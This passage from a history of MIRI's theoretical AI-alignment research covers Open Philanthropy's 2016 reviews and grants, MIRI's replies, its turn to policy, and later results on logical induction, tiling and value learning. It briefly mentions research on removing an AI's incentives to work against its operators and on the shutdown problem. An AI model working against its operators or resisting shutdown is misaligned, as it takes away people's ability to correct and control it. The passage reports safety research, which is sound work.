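| Approximate answers to questions too hard to compute (draft) | Two advisers, two outsiders | Very mixed |
| "Inductive Coherence" | Two advisers, two outsiders | Nontrivial but unimpressive |
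| "Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays" | Two advisers, two outsiders | Nontrivial but unimpressive |
| Logical induction (unpublished) | Christiano and programme officer Daniel Dewey | No outside review |

Dewey separately spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda. After a day-long meeting, the advisers judged the combined output comparable to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. They generally did not think solving the agenda's problems would be crucial to reducing AI risk. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the route AI has taken so far, led to transformative AI within 20 years. Christiano, who had thought about these questions longest, was the most optimistic.

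Four of the five results reviewed were about logical uncertainty and the other was about self-reference, so the reviewers did not assess the work on decision theory, corrigibility or value learning. MIRI chose the results and, at Open Philanthropy's request, favoured work by newer staff, partly because Christiano had helped with some of the older work.

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 after deciding against a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more researchers. It was unsure of its assessment, wanted to support unusual approaches, and credited MIRI with describing the alignment problem in depth as early as 2001, but it worried that MIRI's undiplomatic communication had put mainstream researchers off the subject.

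### MIRI's reply

MIRI (2016) told its supporters that the reviews were "generally negative" and the criticisms mostly reasonable. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers*, agreed that neither "Inductive Coherence" nor "Asymptotic Convergence" was compelling alone. "Inductive Coherence" gave a way to respect logical relationships, so that the probabilities of two incompatible statements never add up to more than 1. "Asymptotic Convergence" gave a way to learn from patterns, such as considering a distant digit of pi equally likely to be 3 or 5 after seeing many earlier digits. The simplest ways of doing these two things conflicted, and attempts to combine them had led to logical induction.

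One outside reviewer found errors in a central proof in the second paper, and a colleague of Soares published clarifications. Another reviewer complained that the papers had no natural examples in which the new method gave sensible probabilities and older methods did not. Soares accepted that this was a weakness.

Some objections repeated those of 2013. An adviser thought the Löbian obstacle would not affect real AI systems, because they would rely on rough methods rather than proofs. Soares agreed about the methods, but argued that if the ideal they approximate does not work, the approximation probably will not work well either. The adviser also suggested giving an agent enough extra axioms to trust some large finite number of successors. Soares answered that MIRI was studying the obstacle as a symptom of something nobody understood about reasoning, and did not plan to build such agents.

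Another adviser preferred research like the correction found for Q-learning, a common training method that systematically overestimates how good situations are. The correction also improved the performance of modern systems. Soares thought this work was valuable but expected other people to do it without MIRI. He traced much of the disagreement to two questions. He thought that aligning an AI whose reasoning nobody understood in principle would be harder than the advisers expected, and that basic research was more likely than they believed to change which kind of AI people built first.

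Yudkowsky had sent his own comments before the reviews. He expected the techniques that would eventually make AI safe to have simple core ideas that fit in three paragraphs, and to look obvious to anyone who had not spent years on the problem. He took a difficult proof as a sign that MIRI was still confused. If he was right, unimpressed reviewers are poor evidence that the research was failing. Their reaction isn't evidence that it was succeeding either, so a donor would need another way to judge it.

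A year later Open Philanthropy changed its mind about the funding and gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, largely because an outstanding machine learning researcher had written a very positive review of logical induction (Open Philanthropy, 2017). It was still sceptical of the research because of most of its advisers' opinions, but it now saw a stronger case that the work had some chance of being extremely valuable. It later gave MIRI another $2.65 million over two years (*Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)*, 2019).

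### From theory to policy

Before the first grant, MIRI had begun to pursue several approaches at once, in case some of the problems had no practical solution. In May 2016 it announced a second agenda, on the safety of systems descended from existing machine learning. MIRI's *New paper* (2016) describes some of the topics, such as limiting how much effort a system puts into a decision, limiting how much it changes the world, and removing its incentives to work against its operators.

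MIRI later judged that progress was too slow, closed its in-house theory team and turned to policy. The last theoretical papers on MIRI's publication list, as copied in Longterm Wiki's *MIRI All Publications Index*, date from 2021. One of them, "Cartesian Frames" by Garrabrant and two co-authors, is about how to divide a world into an agent and its environment. The list has no articles from 2022 or 2023. The six from 2024 and 2025 are about AI governance, including how to verify international agreements and the technical requirements for halting dangerous AI activities.

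Others have continued the theoretical work. Demski, who co-wrote "Inductive Coherence", published the tiling results for updateless agents with two colleagues in 2025. Duclaux and colleagues published new results on cooperation between programs in 2026. In May 2025 James Payor posted *Working through a small tiling result* on LessWrong. He asked for references and discussion, and acknowledged that another reader had suggested his main idea 13 years earlier.

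Logical uncertainty came closest to an accepted answer. In 2014 Soares and Fallenstein had no satisfactory way to assign starting probabilities to mathematical statements. Hutter and colleagues had defined an assignment with attractive properties, but Sawin and Demski had proved that no computer could approximate it. Logical induction gave researchers a precise standard that a computer can meet, though far too slowly to use.

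The other topics have partial results at best. Logical counterfactuals still have no accepted definition, and the newest tiling theorems depend on assumptions that their discoverers consider very strong. Armstrong's utility indifference did not settle the shutdown problem. Yudkowsky wrote in 2016 that the original version had completely failed, but he counted it as progress because it gave other people a definite proposal to repair. One of the clearest results on value learning is negative. In 2018 Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed that favoring simple explanations is not enough to infer an irrational agent's preferences from its behavior, so an AI that learns from people also needs assumptions about their mistakes.
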